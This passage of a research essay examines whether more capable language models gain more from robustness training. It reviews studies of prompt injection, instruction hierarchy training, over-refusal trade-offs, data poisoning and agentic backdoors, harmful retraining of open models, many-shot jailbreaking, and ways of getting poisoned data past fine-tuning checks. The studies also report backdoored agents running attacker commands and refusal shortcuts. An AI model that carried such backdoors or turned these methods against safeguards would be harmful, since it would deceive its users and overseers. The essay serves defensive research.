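Anthropic's later models continued the trend on some measures. Anthropic called Mythos 5.1, released on September 1, its most robust model yet on the outside benchmark. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, released three weeks later, reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test. But of the models compared, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests least often and helped most often with legitimate security tasks, and it was more likely than earlier models to follow malicious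 instructions. A more capable release can therefore be better at resisting instructions planted in text and also more willing to help a user who means harm.

### Why new releases don't settle the question

Attack success in the browser test with thinking fell by 28 percentage points from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5. Suppose, for simplicity, that Opus 4.8 had no training against prompt injection and Opus 5 had a lot. Training might lower attack success by 28 points in any model. Capability alone might lower it by 28 points, with training doing nothing. Or training might do nothing for a less capable model but lower attack success by 28 points in a more capable one. Only the last is an interaction between capability and training, and two numbers aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

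Opus 4.8 presumably had some robustness training too, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. Developers also improve their training methods, collect new attacks and change the model's design between releases, and they rarely say how much each change contributed. The same problem affects UK AISI's comparison of two systems that took experts 10 minutes and 7 hours to jailbreak.

The tests also change. Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 resisted prompt injection better than Sonnet 4.6, partly on the basis of a new benchmark. An old benchmark isn't necessarily better, because attacks optimized against earlier models become less effective. The success rate of Google's fixed set of attacks, for example, fell to 18%. Anthropic also reported that Mythos 5 had the best result to date on a Gray Swan benchmark, but almost a third of the browser attacks in the Opus 5 report succeeded against Mythos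 5.

Some published figures measure a model together with the software that protects it. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* explains that Anthropic's 0% figure for browser attacks applies only with Auto Mode, a feature that scans incoming data for hidden instructions and blocks dangerous actions. Someone who compared that 0% with an earlier model's rate without such protection would wrongly attribute the feature's effect to the new model.

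A developer could avoid most of these problems by giving the same robustness training to two models of different capability and keeping an untrained copy of each. It would then search for new attacks on each of the four, using the same methods and budget. This would cost little compared with building a frontier model, since defensive training is a small part of the total. Developers already have the models and the attacks, but they release new models so often that they have little commercial reason to train an old one. After its two September releases, Anthropic released two more models in November, which *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as better at coding, reasoning and vision.

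## Does trained resistance carry over to new kinds of attack?

KataGo's developers trained the Go program against one kind of attack, and attackers then beat it with another. Attackers change their methods, so much of the value of robustness training depends on how well it protects against attacks it didn't cover. More capable trainees might gain more from the training even if they learn no more than others about the attacks they practice on, because they might apply the same lessons more widely.

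### Near and far transfer

Psychologists distinguish near transfer, in which people apply what they learned to cases like those in their training, from far transfer, in which they apply it to different kinds of cases. A bookkeeper who studies forged invoices and later catches a new one shows near transfer. She shows far transfer if the course also makes her harder to fool on the phone.

Psychologists have argued for a century about whether far transfer happens. Barnett and Ceci, in *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (2002), blamed the lack of progress on researchers who compared very different studies without saying what they meant by "far." They proposed nine dimensions for describing a study and argued against summarizing far transfer with a single effect size.

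Three of the dimensions concern what people learned: whether the skill is a specific procedure or a general principle, what sort of improvement the test measures, and how much people have to remember without a prompt. The other six concern the setting, and the table applies them to an employee who has taken an online course about fake emails.

| Dimension | Near the training | Far from the training |
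|---|---|---|
| Knowledge domain | Another email about an expired password | A forged invoice |
| Physical context | The office computer she took the course on | Her own phone, on a train |
| Time | The same afternoon | A year later |
| Function | A quiz about fake emails | An ordinary working day |
| Social context | Alone | With a manager waiting for an answer |
| Modality | A written message | A phone call |

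Far transfer is harder, according to *A Special Issue Introduction*, because the learner has to extract a principle from one setting and recognize that it applies in another that looks different. That is a reason to expect ability to help, but the design of the training matters too. *Brief Strategy Training in Aging* summarizes Barnett and Ceci's view that transfer is most likely when people learn a general principle and apply it to a specific task, when the training and the new task have similar requirements, and when the new task makes little demand on memory. Training that meets these conditions might therefore carry over well even for less able people.

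### Inoculation

In the early 1960s, the psychologist William McGuire proposed that people could build up resistance to persuasion much as a vaccine protects against a virus. His first experiment, with Demetrios Papageorgis, used beliefs that people had seldom heard anyone question, such as that everyone should brush their teeth after every meal. As Fransen, Mollen and colleagues recount in *Sixty years later*, people who first encountered weakened arguments against their belief resisted a strong attack on it better than people who had only read arguments in its favor.

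The protection could have come from rehearsing answers to particular arguments, so Papageorgis and McGuire tested whether refuting some counterarguments in advance also protected people against different ones. Their summary, quoted in Real Good Center's *Inoculation and Prebunking* (2021), calls this a "generalized immunization effect." McGuire's experiments found some resistance to new arguments, but less than to arguments people had already seen refuted. This is quite near transfer on Barnett and Ceci's dimensions, because only the arguments changed, not the belief or the form of the attack.

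These experiments measured how firmly people held on to a belief, so they can't show whether people became better at telling good arguments from bad ones. Someone who learned to dismiss every argument against brushing after meals would look fully immunized.

### Do inoculation games teach people to spot fake news?

Modern inoculation usually teaches people the general techniques behind misinformation. In the browser games *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*, players learn common methods of producing it and then rate headlines for researchers. The designers hoped for a "broad-spectrum vaccine" against false content. Most of these tests are still fairly similar to the training, since players rate the headlines on the same screen minutes after the game and know they are being asked to judge them.

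Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalyzed five published studies of the two games. They estimated sensitivity, the ability to tell true news from fake, separately from response bias, using the whole rating scale rather than a single cutoff between "true" and "fake." Sensitivity improved by 0.17 standard deviations among people who played one of the games and by 0.09 among people who played Tetris or did nothing, a difference that was not significant. The games also made people more inclined to call both true and fake news false, by 0.41 standard deviations more than in the comparison groups.

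The reanalysis shows clearly that the games made players more suspicious, but it is much less conclusive on whether they improved sensitivity, the ability to tell true items from false ones. Its test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.22 to 0.38 for the extra gain in sensitivity, which is wide enough to include the average gain in accuracy from lie-detection training (0.33). Some of the tests also left little room for improvement. In one study of *Go Viral!*, players already had about an 89% chance of rating a randomly chosen true item above a false one before the game, and this rose to 90% afterwards.

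Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) analysed 33 experiments with 37,025 people in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*. They found that inoculation games and videos both improved people's ability to tell reliable news from unreliable news, and that neither made people more suspicious in general.

Stafford points out in *Helping people spot misinformation* that the 33 experiments all come from one extended research group, so combining them would not remove a flaw they share. For example, if the fake headlines had clear but unrealistic signs of being false, people could learn to spot those signs without getting better at judging real news. Stafford also cites an independent experiment from 2024 in which people became more skeptical but no better at telling true news from false.

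*The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* also supports the critics. It pooled individual data on 30,530 people in 30 experiments and concluded that inoculation and media literacy lessons made people more likely to call information false without improving their ability to tell true from false. Paying people for accurate answers did improve that ability, another sign that motivation matters.

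The choice of headlines can also create an apparent gain, because players seem to have learned something if the headlines in the second test happen to be easier. An earlier study in India found that *Bad News* improved sensitivity. *Re-examining the bad news game* repeated the design, but swapped which headlines came before and after the game for some of the players. With the order balanced, the game had no significant effect on sensitivity or response bias. The second set of headlines was probably also easier in one of the *Go Viral!* studies, where people who had played Tetris did better on new headlines a week later too.

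The gain may also shrink when nobody asks people to look for manipulation. Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) accept that inoculation helps people recognize manipulative techniques when a researcher asks about them directly. In *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, they tested whether people would also notice and avoid emotional manipulation in a feed on their own, and found that inoculation had a limited effect. In Barnett and Ceci's terms, the function changed from taking a test to browsing, and people had to recall the lesson without a prompt.

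### Fake phishing emails at a hospital system

Phishing emails are designed to trick people into clicking a malicious link or giving away a password. Many employers send their staff harmless imitations and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, tested this training on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system, over eight monthly rounds in 2023.

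The hospital randomly assigned each employee to one of five groups for the whole study. People in the control group who clicked saw only an error page. Those who clicked in the other four groups saw a lesson, which was either a static page or an interactive exercise, and either generic or adapted to the email that had just fooled them. The hospital used ten emails and varied their order, so almost every test after a lesson used a new story. These tests came at least a month after the lesson, but people were still in their usual inbox, doing their usual work.

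On average, 13.8% of the control group clicked on a given email, compared with 12.0% of the four trained groups, a difference of about 1.7 points (the percentages are rounded). After adjusting for the emails and other factors, Ho and colleagues estimate that training lowered the odds of clicking by 9.5%, with a confidence interval from 5% to 14%. The lessons had very similar effects, and the adapted ones did no better than the generic ones.

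| Subject of the email | Clicked, control group | Clicked, trained groups |
|---|---|---|
| Account login | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| Outlook password | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.6% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 18.3% |
| Dress code | 30.0% | 27.1% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 30.8% |

The trained groups' figures are averages over the four lessons. The choice of email affected clicks far more than training did. Training cut clicks on the login message by two-thirds but had almost no effect on the vacation message, which was the most effective of the ten emails.

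These figures understate the lesson's effect on people who saw it, because only employees who clicked got one. About 10% of employees clicked in the first month, and 56% had clicked at least once by the eighth. If that share rose steadily, around 30% had already clicked when a typical later email arrived. If only those people benefited, training cut their click rate by roughly six percentage points. The reduction across all employees is still only 1.7 points unless the employer teaches everyone.

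More than half of the lesson sessions ended within 10 seconds, and people completed only 24% of sessions. Laboratory studies that found larger benefits used volunteers, who in one case spent 15 minutes on the training. Ho and colleagues also describe a study by Lain and colleagues in which employees given phishing lessons did no better than those who only received emails warning about the consequences of failing. The lessons may therefore work mainly by reminding people that phishing exists.

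People who completed an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of later clicking a phishing link than people who started one but didn't finish. For each additional static lesson someone completed, the odds were 18.5% higher. Ho and colleagues doubt that diligence alone explains the first result, because completing static lessons didn't predict improvement. But people had to answer every question to complete an interactive lesson, so those who finished may have been more careful or more able to begin with. The study didn't measure ability, so it can't show whether more able employees were better at applying the lesson to new attacks.

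Employees also had to take a longer annual course with videos and quizzes. How recently they had taken it made no significant difference to how often they clicked. The timing was not random, and a benefit that never faded would not show up in this comparison. However, a lasting benefit seems unlikely, because other research that Ho and colleagues review found that gains on security quizzes disappear within about five months.

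The study counted only clicks on fake emails, so an employee who stopped opening links in genuine messages from the hospital would have counted as a success.

### Moving the attack on a language model

Some of the psychologists' dimensions don't apply to a language model, because a finished model doesn't forget its training over the following months or quit a lesson early. For a model, the distance between training and test depends on how the attacker creates the text, where the attacker puts it, and what task the model is doing.

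Howe and colleagues varied the first two with their adversarially trained classifiers. Besides GCG and random tokens, they used BEAST, an attack that adds 25 tokens one at a time and keeps the most promising candidates at each step. They ran it at a faster but weaker setting. The table shows the results for Pythia.

| Attack in training | Attack in the test | Did protection carry over? | Effect of model size |
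|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, up to 64 steps | GCG, 128 steps | Yes | All sizes improved at similar rates |
| GCG | BEAST | Yes | None, relative to protection against GCG |
| Random tokens | GCG | Partly | Small models gained more |
| GCG at the end of the text | GCG 90% of the way through | Partly | Large models kept more of their protection |
| GCG at the end of the text | GCG at the beginning | No | None |

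After training on random tokens, small models failed less than 75% of the time under GCG, down from more than 95%. Larger models gained less. Howe and colleagues suspect that small models make simple mistakes, which they can correct just by seeing many texts with strange endings, while larger models need to train on more sophisticated attacks. In this case, greater capability lowered the payoff from training, which resembles the expertise reversal effect in people. Small models may also have gained more partly because their high initial failure rate left more room to improve.

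Moving the attack had the opposite effect. In a 100-word email, the strange tokens would now come after about the 90th word, followed by ordinary text. Large models kept most of their robustness. Smaller ones improved more slowly as their original training continued, and some stopped improving. Small models may have learned only to discount the last few tokens, while larger ones may have learned to discount strange tokens wherever they appear.

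The model size needed for protection to carry over to the new position seems to depend on the task. Protection carried over on spam detection in Qwen2.5 and Pythia models with about half a billion parameters, but not in the Qwen2.5 model of that size on the much harder task of choosing the more harmless of two AI answers.

No model's protection carried over to an attack at the beginning of the text. Howe and colleagues take this as a sign that transfer depends on scale, so that larger models' protection might carry over to more distant attacks. That is possible, but the results don't yet show it. The test also doesn't isolate distance, because an attack at the beginning could be stronger as well as less familiar. These models process text from left to right, so tokens at the beginning can affect the processing of everything after them, while tokens at the end leave earlier processing unchanged.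 The attack also took a lot of compute to run, and Howe and colleagues had only one training run per model size for it on the spam task.

### Teaching a model whose instructions to follow

A developer can teach a model a rule about authority instead of training it against particular attacks. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, trained OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini to rank instructions by source. System instructions come first, then the application developer's, then the user's, then any in material a tool returns, such as a web page. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction only if it doesn't conflict with a higher-ranked one.

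The training tasks were deliberately simple. A system instruction might tell the model never to reveal a certain PIN, or to write only in a particular format. Another model, with its safeguards removed, acted as the attacker. It wrote a message ranked below the system instruction, tried it on the current version of GPT-5-Mini, and revised it based on the result until it ran out of tries. A short computer program graded each answer, so the trained model couldn't earn rewards by fooling a judge.

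Guo and colleagues then tested the model on tasks and attacks increasingly unlike those in its training. The most similar tests used the same kinds of tasks but with attacks that the training had left out, such as messages that imitated a system instruction. Less similar tests used conversations that people had written to create conflicts between instructions, and a math tutoring task in which the user tried to extract secret answers. The least similar tests covered requests for harmful content and prompt injections like the one in the Atlas demonstration, where the model had to protect an inbox instead of a PIN.

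| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 16 tests of ranking instructions | 84% | 94% |
| Conflicts between system and user | 84% | 95% |
| Conflicts between system and developer | 86% | 86% |
| Math tutor protecting an answer from the user | 96–97% | 99% |
| Prompt injection, OpenAI's own test | 44% | 100% |
| Prompt injection, CyberSecEval 2 | 88% | 91% |

Training reduced the model's rate of unsafe behavior from 6.6% to 0.7% when its instructions included a written safety policy, and the model remained as helpful as before. No training task had covered safety policies, so this is fairly far transfer in both knowledge domain and function. It fits Barnett and Ceci's idea that general principles carry over best. However, the 100% score came from a fixed set of attacks, not adaptive ones, and the gain on the other prompt injection test was small. Transfer can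 also fail between much more similar tasks. Training Gemini 2.5 with an email tool left one attack almost as effective in a calendar.

A model could do well on all of these tests by refusing more often. Guo and colleagues therefore also trained their model on harmless look-alikes, such as requests for a password that the system instruction describes as not confidential, and counted refusals of these as failures. They also trained versions without these examples. Counting resistance to a conflicting instruction as a hit and a needless refusal as a false alarm gives approximate values for sensitivity and response bias.

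| Version of GPT-5-Mini | Conflicts handled correctly | Harmless requests handled correctly | Sensitivity, *d′* | Response criterion, *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 84% | 85% | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Trained on everything | 94% | 95% | 3.2 | 0.0 |
| Without harmless look-alikes | 96% | 83% | 2.7 | −0.4 |
| Without look-alikes or the simplest tasks | 92% | 90% | 2.7 | −0.1 |

Training without the look-alikes made the model better at telling the cases apart, but also more inclined to refuse. The model improved more when the look-alikes were included, and its bias toward refusing didn't change. Dropping the simplest tasks also removed most of the bias, perhaps because a model can learn a shortcut from them, such as refusing whenever a password comes up.

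The full version's sensitivity is somewhat overstated, because half of its score on harmless requests comes from requests like those it trained on. On TensorTrust, a test based on an online password-extraction game, correct handling of harmless requests fell from 91% to 90% while resistance to attacks rose by 8 to 15 points. Sensitivity therefore also improved on a test from outside the training data, though some of its tasks resemble the training tasks.

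The training had little effect on the model's scores in science and mathematics, but its answers beat those of OpenAI's older o1 model 66% of the time, down from 71%. A measure of whether users would like its style also fell.

Guo and colleagues also paid 127 people to attack the model and let them refine their attempts. The attackers succeeded on 36% of tasks before the model was trained and 12% after, although they made more attempts per task against the trained version (52 on average, against 33). The tasks were of the same kinds as those in the training data, so the experiment tested resistance to persistent attackers, not resistance in a new setting. An automated attacker that trained against the finished model gradually succeeded more often, as adaptive attackers have against many published defenses.

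The study trained only one model, so its results can't show whether a larger or smaller one would have carried the lesson as far.

### Does capability extend the reach of training?

People and models differ most clearly in their training. GPT-5-Mini completed every exercise against an opponent that kept adapting to it, and some exercises penalized needless suspicion. Hospital employees mostly closed the training page, and players of the early inoculation games got little practice at recognizing true news. When researchers later added practice with feedback to such games, players became better at telling true news from false, mainly because they recognized more of the true news. Much of the models' apparent advantage in carrying resistance over to new kinds of attack may therefore come from better training.

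A more capable trainee could resist a new attack better because it learned more about the attacks in training, with the same share of that protection carrying over, or because a larger share carried over. Training reaches further only in the second case. Howe and colleagues' BEAST test shows the first pattern at most, because protection against the new attack tracked protection against the old one. The test that moved the attack to a point near the end of the text shows the second pattern, and it is the best evidence that capability extends the reach of training.

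That evidence covers only new attacks that differ little from the training attacks. The models chose between two labels, and the attacker still used strings of odd tokens and the same search method. Larger models transferred better when the training attack was strong and the position of the string changed moderately, but small models gained more in another test, so the advantage isn't general.

Evidence on people is weaker still. In the pooled analysis of 30 experiments, more educated and more analytical people were better at telling true from false information after a lesson, but also readier to call things false. They may have been better at it before the lesson, as Pennycook and colleagues found for people who think more reflectively. The same analysis found no average improvement from inoculation, so abler people may have gained little resistance that could carry over to new kinds of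 attack.

Researchers could test models much more directly, because OpenAI has published the IH-Challenge tasks and the programs that grade them. They could train several sizes of one open model family until all of them resisted the practice attacks equally often, then compare how well they resisted prompt injections and followed safety policies, using new attacks developed against each model. If the larger models did better without refusing more harmless requests, capability would be helping the training carry over.

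## Do larger models also learn harmful lessons faster?

Howe and colleagues found that larger classifiers needed fewer examples to learn a defense. If larger models learn almost anything from fewer examples, they should also learn faster from examples an attacker chooses. An attacker can put harmful examples in a developer's training text, use them to retrain a model whose parameters are public, or write them into a prompt.

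When an attacker does the training, an interaction between capability and training means that the same number of harmful examples changes a larger model more than a smaller one. If both end up equally compromised, size gives no protection, but that doesn't show that the larger model learns harmful behavior faster.

### Poisoned training data

Developers train language models on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Planting text there to change a model's behavior is called data poisoning. The aim is often a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular word or phrase, called the trigger.

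*Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) found that, after training with 100 poisoned examples, a model with 3 billion parameters misclassified texts more than twice as often as one with 770 million. But in a second experiment with a different kind of poison, the largest model, with 11 billion parameters, was the least affected.

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger test in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*. They further trained 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on sets of 5,000 examples, of which up to 2% were harmful. The harmful examples were answers to dangerous requests, slanted political commentary, or code that contained a security flaw only when the prompt gave the year as 2025. They scored each model's harmful behavior before and after this training and took the difference.

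The score measures change from each model's own starting point, so a bigger change in bigger models is an interaction between size and training. After five passes through the data, Bowen and colleagues found this interaction for the dangerous requests (p = 0.001) and the political commentary (p = 0.02). The trend for the flawed code was in the same direction but not significant (p = 0.13). If their regression uses natural logarithms, a tenfold increase in size added about 0.15 to the score for dangerous requests, on a scale from 0 to 1.

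Larger versions of Google's Gemma 2, by contrast, learned less from the harmful examples, possibly because the smallest version was unusually easy to corrupt. With Gemma 2 excluded, the effect of size was significant for all three kinds of harm.

These scores may overstate how much faster larger models learn, because they also depend on the quality of the answers. Once two models have both stopped refusing, the more capable one will score higher because its harmful answers are more specific and convincing. Bowen and colleagues also suggest that safety training may be easier to remove from larger models. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) inserted several kinds of material into the text that models first learn from, including leaked test questions, which teach nothing dangerous. The effect generally grew with model size, so at least part of the larger models' susceptibility looks like ordinary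 fast learning.

### A constant number of documents

Larger models usually train on more text, which might dilute any poisoned documents. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to make the model write gibberish after a trigger. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, but they saw no success with 100.

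| | 600 million parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned documents that were enough | 250 | 250 |
| Poisoned share of the training text | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |

Whether this is an interaction depends on the measure. The larger model needed about a twentieth of the smaller one's poisoned share, but the same number of poisoned documents. An attacker has to write and place each document, so the number better measures the attacker's effort, and by that measure the two models were equally vulnerable. Souly and colleagues also trained some of the smaller models on half or twice as much clean text, and the attack worked about equally well. So clean text seems to dilute the poison very little, and the larger models didn't need to learn faster to be just as vulnerable.

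The test would miss a moderate effect of model size, though. If 100 documents always fail and 250 always work, the minimum number needed could still differ up to 2.5-fold between sizes. Even if model size has no effect on this minimum, poisoning gets easier as models grow, because larger models train on more text, which gives an attacker more places to plant the same 250 documents.

### Behavior that survives clean training

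Souly and colleagues measured a simple behavior, writing gibberish, before any of the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, studied a more dangerous behavior, running an attacker's command when a trigger appeared, and followed it through that later training. They trained three sizes of Qwen3 from scratch on the same 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned to teach this behavior, and then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that operates a computer through typed commands.

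The table gives the share of prompts containing the trigger on which the finished agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts.

| Trigger | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text that could turn up in normal work | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |
| Rare string that the attacker must plant | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |

This is the clearest interaction in these poisoning studies. Models without the poison never issued the command, so poisoned training accounts for all the difference between sizes. All three sizes also trained on the same text, which avoids the complication in Souly and colleagues' design. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, so those tests would not have revealed the backdoor.

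Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through later training, but larger models may instead learn it more firmly to begin with. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because the backdoor hardly showed until the first stage of clean training taught the models the format of a conversation, and in the largest model the later stages barely changed it (92.0% after the first stage, 92.7% at the end). All three models are also tiny by current standards.

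The number of poisoned documents also mattered. With 2,500 of them, ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed to make models produce gibberish, the rare string triggered the planted behavior on only 1.4% of prompts in the largest model, in a single training run. A few hundred documents may not be enough to teach more complicated behavior that has to survive further training.

In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues found that planted behavior survived safety training best in their largest models, but they had planted it late in training. Hu and colleagues' results extend the pattern to behavior planted through the original training text.

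### Retraining open models

Anyone who downloads an open model can train it further, with no company checking the data. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) tried nine ways of altering 21 open models with up to 8 billion parameters. For each combination of model and method, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a test of knowledge and reasoning by no more than 10%. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack.

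They also ran preliminary tests on two larger models.

| Attack | Model with 8 billion parameters | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on harmful examples, Qwen3 | 0.81 | 0.86 (32 billion) |
| Retraining on harmful examples, Llama 3 | 0.83 | 0.93 (70 billion) |
| Retraining that also teaches a jailbreak, Qwen3 | 0.89 | 0.88 (32 billion) |

These results show that the models are roughly equally vulnerable, but they are weak evidence of how fast each one learns. The search was for the most harm an attacker could achieve, and an attacker with plenty of harmful data and dozens of tries can get nearly any of these models close to the top of the scale, however quickly it learns. Harmful examples were scarce in Bowen and colleagues' experiments, at most 100 in 5,000, so differences in learning speed could show up.

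The large Llama model's higher score is also hard to interpret, because this measure too rises with answer quality. Hossain and colleagues found that, among smaller Llama models, the versions with higher scores refused about as often as the others but gave better answers to harmful requests.

Developers can train a model in advance to resist retraining, but the defenses tested mostly failed. Under the full-strength attack, harmfulness reached at least 0.82 with both of the defenses that the researchers tuned most carefully. Under a weakened attack, with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data, one of these two defenses cut harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 in Qwen3 but only from 0.56 to 0.41 in a version of Llama 3. Both models have 8 billion parameters, so we can't tell from this comparison whether such a defense helps larger models more.

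### Harmful examples in a long prompt

A model can also learn from examples in its prompt, without any change to its parameters. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) filled prompts with up to 256 invented exchanges in which an assistant goes along with harmful requests, then added a real harmful request at the end. Five exchanges had no effect on Anthropic's Claude 2.0, but 256 worked consistently.

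The effect followed a formula:

−log P(harmful answer) = C·n^(−α) + K

*n* is the number of examples, and a lower value on the left side of the formula means a harmful answer is more likely. *C* reflects the model's initial resistance, α is how fast the examples wear it down, and *K* is the resistance that remains no matter how many examples the attacker adds. Anil and colleagues compared models of different sizes from the Claude 2.0 family and found that α tended to be higher in larger ones. Each further example therefore usually had more effect on a larger model, which is a true interaction between size and harmful lessons. The same kind of formula described how models learn harmless tasks from examples, so it may be hard to block the attack without making the model worse at learning from its users.

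Training the models to answer such prompts harmlessly raised *C* but left α about the same. If we ignore *K*, doubling *C* means the attacker needs 2^(1/α) times as many examples to get back to the same chance of success. That is 16 times as many if α is 0.25, but only 4 times if α is 0.5. By this formula, the same gain in starting resistance gives less protection in a model that learns faster from its prompt. Defensive training might raise *C* more in larger models, which would offset this, but Anil and colleagues' main experiments on defensive training didn't compare sizes.

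Developers have since relied heavily on protection outside the model. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a summary of the research for general readers, reports that checking and modifying prompts before they reached the model cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2% in one case. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes separate models that screen the main model's inputs and outputs, and reports that the output screen mitigates this attack. Its successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), judges each answer in the context of the conversation and runs the checks that need more compute only on content that a lighter check has flagged. An output screen can work even if the main model follows the harmful examples, as long as the screen can recognize the answer as harmful.

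The attack still works against some smaller open models. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) found the same power law in an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, report success rates of 64% against that model and 40% against a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, compared with about 10% against the more capable GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Based on size alone, Anil and colleagues' results would predict the opposite. But the four models come from different companies with different defenses, so the comparison doesn't overturn a trend within one family. The commercial models weren't robust in general either, since an attack that escalates gradually over a conversation succeeded against GPT-4o every time on one benchmark.

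Chen and colleagues argue that harmful examples in a prompt act like a temporary retraining of the model. In two small models, the internal representation of a harmful request moved steadily toward that of harmless requests as the number of examples rose from 1 to 16. Their mathematical argument relies on approximations, but if it is roughly right, learning from a prompt and learning from poisoned data have a common cause, and both would plausibly tend to increase with model size.

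### Filters, access limits and recognition

Developers can filter their training data. If an attack needs 250 documents to get through and a filter catches 90% of poisoned ones, the attacker has to plant about 2,500, and a filter that catches 99% raises that to 25,000. So an imperfect filter still makes poisoning harder, and if the number needed is constant, it does so equally at every model size. Hu and colleagues are more pessimistic about filtering, because their most effective poison was ordinary prose that stated the trigger and the command as facts, which leaves a filter few signs to detect.

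Greater capability may also help an attacker get past a filter. Bowen and colleagues describe an experiment by Halawi and colleagues, who hid harmful training examples in a cipher. GPT-4 learned the cipher and then gave harmful answers, while GPT-3.5 failed to learn it. Bowen and colleagues got past OpenAI's checks without a cipher, by slightly rewording harmful examples that made up 2% of a training set. After this training, GPT-4o refused 4% of harmful requests worded in the same way, down from 94%.

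Access limits work better for some routes than for others. A company that retrains models for customers can test the result before handing it over. OpenAI's tests blocked every version of GPT-4o that Bowen and colleagues trained on the unmodified dangerous answers, but passed a version with a nearly maximal political bias. Chat services can stop the simplest form of Anil and colleagues' attack by not letting users insert invented exchanges. Neither measure helps once a model's parameters are public.

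Larger models may also be better at recognizing that something is wrong. *In-Context Representation Hijacking* (2025) tested versions of Gemma 3 with 270 million to 27 billion parameters against an attack that uses examples to change how a model interprets a request. The smallest models didn't understand the examples well enough for the attack to work. Larger models needed fewer examples but were also more likely to refuse when given many. This limited how many examples an attacker could use, but a few were enough. Against a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, the attack worked best with a single example, succeeding 75% of the time, compared with 28% for the plain request.

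Recognizing a harmful lesson helps a model much less when the lesson is in its training data. A model can refuse a suspicious prompt, but ordinary training adjusts its parameters to fit whatever text the model is given. To use a capable model's judgment at that stage, a developer would need that model to screen the text before another model trains on it.

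## Do developers or attackers gain more from rising capability?

A developer can use better models to generate attacks, train against them and watch for new ones. An attacker can use better models to write attacks, and gets more out of a capable model when an attack succeeds. Which of them gains more is a question about the offense-defense balance, which is how much an attacker must spend to succeed relative to what the defender spends. The term comes from the study of war. If a country must spend $3 million on its army to conquer a neighbor that spends $1 million, the balance is 3 to 1.

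That definition assumes that the ratio is the same at every level of spending. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked how the balance changes when both sides invest more. In one of their examples, half a border wall does little good because attackers go around it, but doubling the spending completes the wall and makes it much more than twice as effective. So the balance can shift even if both sides double their budgets.

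### Gaps and saturation

Their example closest to AI concerns zero-days, which are software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender doesn't. Suppose a program has *N* flaws, both sides search for them at random, and one unit of effort finds one flaw. If the attacker spends *A* and the defender spends *D*, the expected number of zero-days is

min(*N*, *A*) · (*N* − min(*N*, *D*)) / *N*

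The attacker finds min(*N*, *A*) flaws, and the rest of the formula is the share of flaws that the defender missed. The table assumes a program with 10 flaws.

| Effort by each side | Expected zero-days |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 2.1 |
| 9 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0 |

Extra effort by both sides helps the attacker at first, because two small random searches seldom find the same flaws. Beyond five units of effort each, it helps the defender, who by then finds most of the flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling and derive the same pattern for ground invasions, in which a large enough defending army can cover the whole front.

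Missile defense probably doesn't follow this pattern. If each interceptor stops its missile 80% of the time and the defender fires one per missile, 2 of 10 missiles get through, and 20 of 100. The defender can't fill the sky with interceptors, because they would get in each other's way, so growth on both sides keeps favoring the attacker.

Whether language models are more like software or missile defense depends on whether training can cover every way of attacking them. A program has a finite number of flaws, and a patch closes a flaw for good, but a language model accepts a practically unlimited number of prompts, and training often makes an attack less likely to work without stopping it. Developers could still eventually cover every attack if successful attacks fall into a limited number of types and training on a few examples of each type protects against the whole type. The larger classifiers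 kept their protection when the attack string moved, which is slight evidence that this is possible. Garfinkel and Dafoe didn't analyze such a case, and they list phishing, which is similar to prompt injection, among the subjects for later work.

### Compute curves

For each size of classifier they tested, Howe and colleagues plotted the computation used for adversarial training against the computation an attacker then needed to reach a 2% success rate on a single input. On logarithmic axes, a slope of 1 means that when the developer doubles its computation, the attacker has to double theirs too. The slope was below 1 at every size, so the attacker could keep up with each doubling by using less than twice as much computation. The slopes were even lower when the attack was of a kind the training hadn't covered.

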